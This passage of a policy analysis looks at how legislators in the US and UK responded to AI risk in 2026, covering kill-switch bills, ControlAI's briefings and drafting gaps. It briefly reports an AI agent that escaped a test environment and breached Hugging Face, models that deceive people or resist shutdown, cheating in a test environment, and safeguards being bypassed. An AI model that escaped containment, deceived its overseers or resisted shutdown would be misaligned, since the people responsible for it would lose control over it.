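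Marcus calls the bill naive about the difficulty of measuring AI, and its definitions give that criticism some support. In Sanders and Casar's summary, superintelligence includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Today's best models arguably do that already, so a prosecutor might apply a ban meant for future systems to existing products. According to Stan, the bill's text requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, which is narrower but doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics" such as the capacity to deceive humans, which current models already have.

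Supporters can answer that a law doesn't have to define superintelligence if it limits computing power instead, as MIRI's proposal and the bill's pause both do. Officials can measure computing power much more easily, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of it. Scher and colleagues therefore set their limit very low and would also restrict some research on algorithms. Inspectors would find that research much harder to monitor than a building full of chips. Aguirre's wording avoids a fixed limit by covering whatever goes beyond the current frontier, but it leaves the independent authority to decide what counts as enough proof.

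## What moves legislators: research findings, incidents or party

All four approaches depend on legislators responding to evidence at some point. Researchers have tested how politicians respond to evidence about ordinary policies, and the events of 2026 give some idea of how Congress responds to AI incidents.

### What politicians do with research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with leaders from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much an early-childhood program would help children in their own municipalities. They could then bid for the results of a real study of such a program, using lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. The average bid was worth about $36. Officials who saw a result generally moved their estimates toward it, and moved them further if the study was large.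 About a quarter did not change their estimates.

The other experiment looked at what mayors did. The researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. The letters are cheap, and several studies had found that they increase payment. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff whether their municipality was sending the letters. In the control group, 32% were. Attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so being invited raised it by about four points on average, which is still a lot for a short talk.

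In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, Daniel Bergan and colleagues describe an experiment with 232 elected local officials in the United States. Each official read evidence about two of four policies: cash assistance, rent control, stand-your-ground laws and focused deterrence (a strategy for reducing crime). The evidence was either strong (several large studies) or weak (one small study or an anecdote). Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence hardly changed it. Conservatives found even strong evidence for cash assistance less convincing, but ideology made no such difference for strong evidence on the other three policies.

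In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues showed 954 Danish politicians figures on how satisfied people were with two service providers and asked which provider did better. Some politicians saw neutral names, while others were told that one provider was public and the other private. Those who were told often misread figures that contradicted their views on privatisation. The researchers had expected more evidence to overcome this bias, but politicians who received more of it relied on their prior attitudes even more.

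The subject probably explains much of the difference. Privatisation is one of the main issues dividing left and right, so a Danish politician who read the figures correctly sometimes had to concede a point to the other side. Few Brazilian mayors are likely to have had strong views on reminder letters. The studies also measured different things. Bergan's officials changed their views on fairly partisan policies, but an official whose support rises from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale will still vote no. A Brazilian mayor can start sending letters without anyone else's vote, whereas a member of Congress has to persuade a majority of both chambers.

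These results don't transfer easily to a catastrophe that has never happened. The Brazilian officials gave more weight to large samples, which don't exist for an unprecedented risk. Much of the evidence about dangerous AI is weak by Bergan's standard because it comes from single incidents or single studies, like peralice's test of cheating in one environment. The experiments in Brazil and the United States also dealt with evidence about whether a policy works. Legislators considering an AI law have some evidence of a problem, but almost none that a particular law would solve it.

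Laws often follow incidents, even though Bergan's results suggest that one incident should hardly move a legislator, because it is only an anecdote. One likely reason is that the experimenters asked each official for an opinion on a policy, while most proposals in a real legislature never get that far. An incident can put a proposal on the agenda even if it does little to show that the proposal would work.

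### Policy windows and focusing events

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington to find out why some subjects get attention and others do not. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three largely separate processes: people notice problems, specialists work out proposals, and the public mood and the balance of power change. A *policy window* is a short period when somebody can join the three, often because a problem has suddenly become urgent or an election has put new people in charge. Specialists may have been promoting their solution for years before a suitable problem comes along. If nobody has a proposal ready, the window may close before anyone can write one.

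In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, one of the things that open these windows. He defined a *focusing event* as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests worse harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effect depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use them.

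Congress, for example, had argued for more than a decade about a federal law on liability for oil spills, partly because members disagreed over whether it should override state laws. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Within 17 months Congress passed a law that let the states keep their own liability laws.

Events that hurt no one can also create opportunities for legislation. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argues that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 created one for AI, and that safety advocates tried to achieve too much with it. To justify strict rules, they had to describe vivid dangers. When later evidence suggested that AI's biological risks were still limited, advocates who had stressed those risks lost credibility. The fight over California's SB 1047 also left behind an organised opposition. Leicht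 thinks advocates might have done better to strengthen government AI safety institutes first and press for binding rules once the harms were more tangible.

This advice works only if smaller harms come before the very large ones, as Leicht acknowledges. It also looks somewhat worse in hindsight, because SB 1047's failure helped lead to SB 53.

### Two drug disasters

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug used to treat infections, made with a poisonous solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. Federal officials could seize the product only because Massengill had mislabeled it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. Congress had been considering a new food and drug law since 1933. It passed one in June 1938 and, in response to the deaths, required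 companies to give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

The next major reform also began before the disaster that people associate with it. Senator Estes Kefauver started hearings on the drug industry in 1959, largely about high prices, and introduced a bill in 1961. By early summer 1962 a Senate committee had weakened it considerably. In July the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Congress unanimously passed a stronger bill, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

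The most important new rule in 1962 was that companies had to prove a drug was effective as well as safe. This rule would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative, and Kelsey had already used the 1938 law to keep it off the American market. The scandal gave Congress a reason to pass a drug bill, but much of the bill came from earlier proposals by Kefauver and others. After an AI disaster, legislators may likewise pass whatever bill is available, so people who want the response to fit the danger have a good reason to draft it beforehand.

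Disasters do not reliably produce laws. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed. Legislatures can also act without a disaster, as California did with SB 53 and the European Union with the AI Act.

### From incidents to bills in 2026

The number of AI bills in Congress was already rising before the summer. On June 8, PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) linked a growing number of Democratic proposals to voters' worries about AI's effect on their communities. That month, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) also published a draft of a broad federal AI law.

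In June the Commerce Department, without waiting for Congress, put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them later that month. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it had to suspend access for everyone.

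In July an AI agent built on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) opened by noting that the bill came days after a model had gone rogue.

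The bill's wording makes it doubtful that the breach produced it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it. Two days is also very little time to write a bill and find a co-sponsor from the other party. Lieu and Moran may well have had most of the text ready and used the breach to draw attention to it.

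The FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan's bill on audits and transparency for frontier developers, began before the breach. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported it in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* on the same day as the kill switch bill and described it as part of the two legislators' broader June draft.

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). Other current and former employees of the two companies also spoke out. Within about a week, several new bipartisan efforts had begun and sponsors of older bills were promoting them again, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

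Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, demanded a vote on a federal testing program they had proposed a year earlier. They wrote to congressional leaders that the summer's incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about whether AI agents could do serious damage to computer infrastructure.

The Senate had other talks under way. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, hoped to bring legislation before it. OpenAI supported the committee's talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let companies police themselves, according to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*.

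The obstacles to legislation were clear by mid-September. Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-regulate", and President Trump called the danger a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch, even though the warnings were in the news. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, called the chance to act before the midterm elections "essentially shut". The companies signed the voluntary White House accord two weeks later, but Congress passed no AI legislation.

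In October, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposed a bipartisan commission to build agreement, as commissions had done after the Cold War and the September 11 attacks. Meanwhile, Democrats expected to win the midterms and were publishing their own plans. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described a "plethora" of ideas and predicted that none would pass that year.

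Democrats won both chambers on November 3. Later that month Lieu became chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking House post. He wanted Congress to pass the kill switch bill in the lame-duck session, before the new members take their seats, but it was still in committee at the end of November. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a stronger FRONTIER Act. Less than a week later, Axios reported on safety alarms inside the AI companies, and top Democrats responded by demanding new restrictions (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*).

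In the week of November 30, a House group published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls these two the most comprehensive federal proposals so far. Along with the revised FRONTIER Act, they would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

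Congress gave AI far more attention in December than in June, and its members had written more and stronger bills. But it had still not passed a statute on frontier AI.

### How much the incidents explain

The incidents gave legislators new arguments. Hawley and Blumenthal cited them, and in December the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) introduced Democrats' plans by pointing to models that had carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. It is harder to show that the incidents changed how anyone would vote. Some of the main bills predated the breach, and Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills by mid-September, including some meant to help the industry grow.

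One important change seems to have more to do with the election than with anything the models did. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. The provision stayed in the bill through the resignations and warnings of September, although many Democrats considered it unacceptable. Trahan's outline, published 16 days after the election, would let states keep stronger laws. By December none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws. This may be because Democrats no longer had to accept limits on state law to get a bill onto the floor.

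Public opinion favored regulation throughout the autumn. A Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek found that 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports an October Reuters poll in which most voters wanted new rules and thought the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough. Congress still did not act before the election, so public opinion alone was probably not enough to move it.

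The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports the kill switch bill, reported that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. This is weak evidence of how much voters cared, because few people would tell a pollster that they oppose safety.

Many voters were also worried about data centers, which need a great deal of electricity and had been causing growing local anger. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate in January, named protection from higher energy costs as one of his priorities. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The election gave control of Congress to people more willing to regulate frontier AI, but voters may not have chosen them for that reason.

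The effect of lobbying is the hardest to judge, because much of it happens in private. Baird thinks that when executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation, the debate about whether to act should be over. But companies can support regulation while favoring weak rules, and critics suspected that the Senate talks would produce weak rules. In November, the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, according to Transformer. This may make legislators less afraid of the industry in 2027.

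Legislators can also respond to events that are poor evidence of AI risk. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that a string of outages in November affected email, banking and air travel, and increased concern about AI. The administration said the outages were not linked. A frightening event can build support for an AI law even if AI did not cause it, and Congress might then pass a law aimed at the wrong danger.

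President Trump did not soften his position as evidence of AI risk accumulated. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) lists several warnings from November alone, including METR's assessment of Anthropic and a government investigation in which leading chatbots helped plan attacks. Trump said in China that the United States opposed "anything to control" AI.

### How AI becomes a party issue

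AI used to divide the parties less. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, following up on an earlier email experiment about AI. They also studied four legislative debates that led to AI regulation in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support for regulation in both parties, even for some types that might have been controversial.

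The survey went to 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states responded, or about 2%. Respondents resembled state legislators as a whole, except that slightly more were Republicans, but people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. The case studies cover only bills that passed, so they could miss bills that failed because of party conflict. Most state bills of that period dealt with particular uses of AI, such as insurance pricing, rather than catastrophic risk.

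Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new issue into a partisan one:

- how people define the problem
- which policy tools they propose
- who takes part in the debate
- which existing area of policy the issue becomes attached to

An algorithm that sets insurance prices can be a consumer issue, a civil rights issue or a technical matter for insurance regulators, and the parties may divide differently over each. Sponsors can choose the policy area where they expect the least resistance, which Jacobson and colleagues call *subsystem shopping*. Opportunities for the parties to work together became rarer as AI became tied to issues already associated with one party, lobbyists became better organised, and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones.

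In 2026 the sponsors of federal bills were still trying different approaches. According to Roll Call, Trahan said her bill would put responsibility in the Commerce Department, "out in the open", rather than inside the national security agencies.

| Proposal | First public version | Sponsors | Department in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing program | September 2025 | A Republican and a Democrat | Energy |
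| FRONTIER Act | July 2026, from a June draft | A Republican and a Democrat | Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | A Democrat and a Republican | Homeland Security |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | An independent and a Democrat | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft, week of November 30, 2026 | Two Democrats and a Republican | Commerce |
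| MONITOR Act | Week of November 30, 2026 | A Democrat | Commerce |

Four of these six proposals have had sponsors from both parties, so frontier AI is not yet a purely partisan issue. Some of the sharpest disagreements in 2026 were among Republicans. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, though he wanted regulation to begin with the industry. In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, also found legislators more willing to regulate than before.

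But the conditions that Jacobson and colleagues associate with polarization are becoming more common. In his September post, Trump compared warnings about AI to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, telling his supporters that doubting the danger was a matter of loyalty. This could have the same effect as telling Danish politicians which provider was private. If a view on AI risk becomes a sign of party membership, additional evidence may persuade fewer people.

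Preemption also divides legislators. Many Democrats now refuse to override state laws, while some supporters of a single national standard say no compromise is possible without one. Legislators who agree that frontier models need oversight can therefore still vote against each other's bills.

Even with majorities in both chambers, Democrats will need Republican votes in 2027 to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump had said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost Congress. An analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, quoted in Claims Journal, thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, or that Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill Congress must pass every year.

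Crises have helped Congress pass laws before. Solender notes that the Congress elected in 2020 passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Only the gun law closely followed a specific disaster of the kind it addressed. Congress passed it in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. That was almost ten years after the Sandy Hook school shooting, and the law was much more modest than many Democrats wanted.

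## How much technical understanding legislators need

A crisis may persuade legislators to pass something, but they still have to decide what. Understanding AI better could get them interested, convince them that the danger is real, or help them choose a remedy that works. Legislators can become interested, and perhaps convinced, with very little technical knowledge. Writing a law that works takes more, because one wrong idea about how companies build and run their models can make the law useless in an emergency.

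### Getting their attention

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. They sent six versions at random. Some told a story, such as Robert Williams's wrongful arrest because of facial recognition. Others gave neutral facts with a fact sheet, and a control group received only some background on the think tank. Half the versions stressed economic and technological competition, and half ethics. Every email invited recipients to a webinar.

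The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, and the researchers concluded that the two worked equally well. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition. Engagement was higher in states with little experience of AI policy and in legislatures with more staff and resources.

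A click shows only that someone in the office, possibly an assistant, was curious enough to open a page, not that the legislator read it, believed it or later voted differently. In an article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff call stories "at least as persuasive" as expert information, a stronger claim than their data support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories could even undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies.

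### Briefing British parliamentarians

Between September 2024 and February 2026, the campaign group ControlAI gave 140 introductory briefings on superintelligence to British parliamentarians and their staff. According to García Martínez, who led them, 42% were for members of the House of Commons, 35% for members of the House of Lords, and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. At 14 of the briefings, only staff were present.

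García Martínez recounts in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that about 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians in the early briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually from occasional use of a chatbot. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian assumed that if a company was building something too dangerous, its board would stop it. Some people thought that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers.

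Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when a model deceives people or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to. This is useful for legislators to know because a law against programming a model to deceive would forbid almost nothing. But the lack of deliberate programming doesn't show how dangerous the deception is, or that better training can't reduce it.

It is also unclear how much the technical explanation mattered. García Martínez writes that she lacks the authority to convince people of an extinction risk on her own, so she shows them a 2023 statement calling it a global priority, signed by prominent scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies, and watches them read the names. Many parliamentarians may have been convinced by who was worried, without being able to judge the reasons.

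ControlAI asked each parliamentarian to support its campaign statement, which mentions extinction. Staff and MPs who saw it beforehand predicted that nobody would sign. The first ten or so supporters were hard to find, and the next 30 or 40 came steadily as the briefings continued. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues and the number grew faster, passing 100 by February 2026. The names already on the statement probably reassured some of the later supporters, so the total is not a good measure of how many people the briefings convinced.

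### Did the briefings cause the support?

García Martínez runs the campaign she describes, so she has an interest in its success. The main outside assessment, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a colleague, is only partly independent. Both belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They disclose this, and also that ControlAI commented on a draft.

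One study compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. In the 16 months to May 2026, ControlAI gained 125 supporters with about three people working on Parliament. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to gain 246. About half of the politicians who met ControlAI and were not already supporters went on to sign its statement. By these figures ControlAI recruited unusually quickly, although the campaigns asked for different things in different political climates. Zero Hour wanted politicians to back a particular bill, which is harder than signing a statement.

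The assessment omits the most important comparison, which is with similar parliamentarians who were not briefed. Politicians who agree to a 45-minute meeting about AI risk may already be worried about it. Other things were also changing, and García Martínez herself mentions the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress.

A better test would assign briefings at random. The political scientist Adam Zelizer did this with about 75 members of a Southern state legislature, as he explained in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and chose four at random for each legislator, so he could compare support for a bill among those he had briefed on it and those he had not. ControlAI could have done something similar by inviting parliamentarians in random order and checking who had signed or spoken about AI before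 the rest were briefed.

### What followed in Parliament

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium. Peers, like the briefings, relied on authority. In one exchange on the subject, which Westminster Brief transcribes, a peer pressed the government by quoting warnings from the head of MI5 and from AISI.

In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding an emergency power over AI to a cyber security bill. His *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems, and would have required the minister to report to Parliament within seven days of using them. ControlAI worked with Sobel on the proposal, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.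 Eleven MPs from several parties co-sponsored it, but the government did not endorse it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. The proposal never came to a vote, though MPs voted on three other amendments and rejected them all when the Commons finished with the bill on June 16, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records.

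Sobel tried again on September 8 with a bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused but was considering narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

The government then moved some way toward the campaigners' position. On October 12 Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He announced planning for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm, and said the government was considering how the cyber security bill could protect against loss of control, for instance by having near misses reported. A week later the government tabled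 an amendment on AI incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a government clause from about the same time that would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, a co-sponsor of Sobel's amendment, was due to lead the Commons chamber's first debate on regulating advanced AI on November 19 (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

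ControlAI probably deserves some credit for getting these proposals onto the agenda, since it helped write one of them, which its supporters sponsored. The government's change of position is harder to attribute, because it came after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July, an incident the Commons science committee raised with Narayan in a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). The government also still opposes the ban that ControlAI most wants.

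### Live demonstrations

Some educators use demonstrations to teach legislators what AI can do. CivAI, a nonprofit that two software engineers started after ChatGPT's release, builds personalised simulations from public information such as a LinkedIn profile. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes a session for legislative staff in Sacramento in May 2025. California Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal let CivAI clone his voice and image, and called the results "strikingly accurate". Other simulations included phishing emails and fake news stories about polling stations closing because of threats. An Arizona election security official who uses CivAI's tool said more people now tell him that they "really get it".

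A demonstration has an advantage over an expert's warning because legislators can see the capability for themselves. But these are the reactions of a volunteer and a user of the tool, and nobody measured the audience's beliefs before and after. Lowenthal is also a technology entrepreneur, so he may have been easier to persuade than most of his colleagues.

Demonstrations suit fraud and deepfakes better than catastrophic risk. A demonstration of voice cloning shows legislators the very thing they are worried about. CivAI has also built a demonstration about biological attacks, but no responsible educator could show an audience that a novice can make a working weapon. At most, legislators would see a model give advice that looks dangerous, and they would still need an expert to tell them whether it was.

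### How a misunderstanding can spoil a clause

Legislators need to understand that an AI model can do harm before customers have it. AI agents can act on the outside world while their developer is still testing them, as the July breach at Hugging Face showed.

Sobel's amendment has the gap this misunderstanding would produce. A minister could use the emergency power only if an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" had helped to compromise important computer systems. Sobel defines "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A model in testing might not meet that definition. If such a model escaped from a British data centre and began disabling hospital computers, the minister apparently could not use the power to shut down the model or the data centre.

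Supporters seem to have wanted the amendment to be broader than its text. According to Computer Weekly, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said it would also help if the government had reason to believe that somebody was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. As written, the amendment would not cover a developer that had kept its system private, or one whose system had not yet compromised anything.

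Location is another problem. The power would apply to data centres in the UK, but Baroness Berger, a ControlAI supporter in the Lords, describes the country as "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models" in Ahmed (2026), *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*. Shutting down a data centre in London would not stop a copy of the same model running in Virginia. Kelly (2026), *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the related criticism that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. The government's October clause, however, is meant to reach companies abroad.

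None of this proves Sobel misunderstood the technology. He told the Commons he has a degree in information systems, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). His amendment also had to fit into a bill about the security of essential services, which may explain its wording. But an MP who believed only released models are dangerous would have seen nothing wrong with the amendment. The American kill switch bill has a similar gap.

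A drafter could fix the definition in one line by adding models in training or testing. Finding the problem takes more care, but not much mathematics. One good method is to check whether the clause would have applied to each serious incident so far. Members of the Lords have used a related technique. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of the bill's definitions to find out whether that definition already covered generative AI.

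### Where legislatures get expertise

Not every member needs this technical understanding, but someone who works for the legislature does. A British MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Congressional offices are larger but cover just as many subjects. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who, in 2025, met a member of Congress who didn't know that people can't learn how a language model works simply by reading it. Committees have more specialised staff, and both Congress and Parliament have research services that answer members' questions.

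Legislators choose the expert witnesses for hearings and question them in public, but they need to know enough to ask good questions and notice evasive answers. In May 2023 Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether he would be qualified to run an agency that regulated AI. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to suggest other people.

Congress once had its own technical experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in the early 1970s and had about 140 permanent staff at its height. A board with equal numbers from each party oversaw it, and its reports usually set out options without recommending one. Congress closed it in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting spending. Critics said that it duplicated other agencies' work and that its reports often arrived too late. Delays would be a more serious problem for AI,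 since an 18-month study might describe models no longer in use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has taken over some of this work and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019.

AI safety institutes have the technical knowledge that most legislatures lack. The UK's AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan, and tests some models before their release. But it belongs to the government, and Parliament can't simply direct its work. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. In September the committee's chair, Byrne, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026) that nobody confirmed the request for almost two months, and that AISI then offered a date when members would be away. A legislature that wants this expertise when drafting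 a bill may need its own specialists, or a legal right to consult the institute's.

### When developers do the teaching

Companies fill much of the gap. In 2024 Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists, according to figures quoted by García Martínez. That is about twice as many as the Office of Technology Assessment ever employed, although most of these companies also lobby on matters such as tax and labor law.

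In Britain, lgonza and a co-author counted 314 AI-related ministerial meetings at the technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, more than the 28 for everyone outside the industry. The figures cover only ministers, whose job includes meeting companies. Ordinary MPs' meetings are not public. But several of the parliamentarians and staff whom ControlAI briefed said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

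Companies also pay for some of the government's expertise. In January 2026 a peer congratulated ministers on a scheme that uses $1 million from Meta to bring AI experts into Whitehall for a year, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The fellows are supposed to build tools for public services, not write regulations, so this is a fairly mild example. In Washington, donors worried about AI risk have also funded fellowships that place technologists in congressional offices.

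When companies teach legislators about AI, selective explanation is a greater danger than lying. A developer might accurately explain how hard a proposed test would be to run but not mention a cheaper one that would work nearly as well. A legislator with no other adviser would be unlikely to notice the omission.

Companies can shape the case for regulation as well as the case against it. ControlAI's briefings rely partly on warnings from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some parliamentarians replied that these executives might be exaggerating to attract investment. García Martínez reasonably responds by citing independent scientists and employees who gave up valuable shares to speak out. But a legislator who believes in the danger mainly because chief executives have warned of it may stop believing in it if those executives say it is under control.

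## How long legislators can wait for better evidence

Legislators who understand the evidence still have to decide whether to vote now or wait for more. Waiting makes sense if clearer evidence will probably arrive in time to pass a law and bring it into force, but it is dangerous if the first clear evidence could be a disaster.

### A simple model of waiting

Suppose a law would cost society C and, if the danger it addresses is real, prevent a harm of size H. The probability that the danger is real is p. The *lead time* is the time between the arrival of usable evidence of a risk and the day a law against it takes effect. If the danger is real and legislators wait, r is the probability that usable evidence will arrive at least one lead time before the harm.

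Acting now costs C whether or not the danger is real. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is not real. If it is real, waiting costs C when the evidence comes in time, because legislators then pass the law, and H when the evidence comes too late. The expected cost of waiting is therefore:

p × [(1 − r) × H + r × C]

If p = 0.05, C = 10 and H = 1,000, the expected loss from acting now is 10. When r is 0.5, the expected loss from waiting is 0.05 × (500 + 5) = 25.25, so acting now is much better. When r is 0.9, the expected loss from waiting is 0.05 × (100 + 9) = 5.45, so waiting is better. The two choices break even when r is about 0.81.

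These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them for AI. With these costs, anyone who thinks the danger is less than 1% likely should wait even if the evidence is certain to come too late, because the expected harm is smaller than the cost of the law. The formula also shows where people disagree. Dickinson and the MIRI researchers could both accept it and reach opposite conclusions by using different values of p and H.

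The law's cost, C, matters just as much. If C is 1 instead of 10, legislators should wait only if r is above about 0.98. This helps explain why disclosure laws, which cost less, have come first. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, recommends starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

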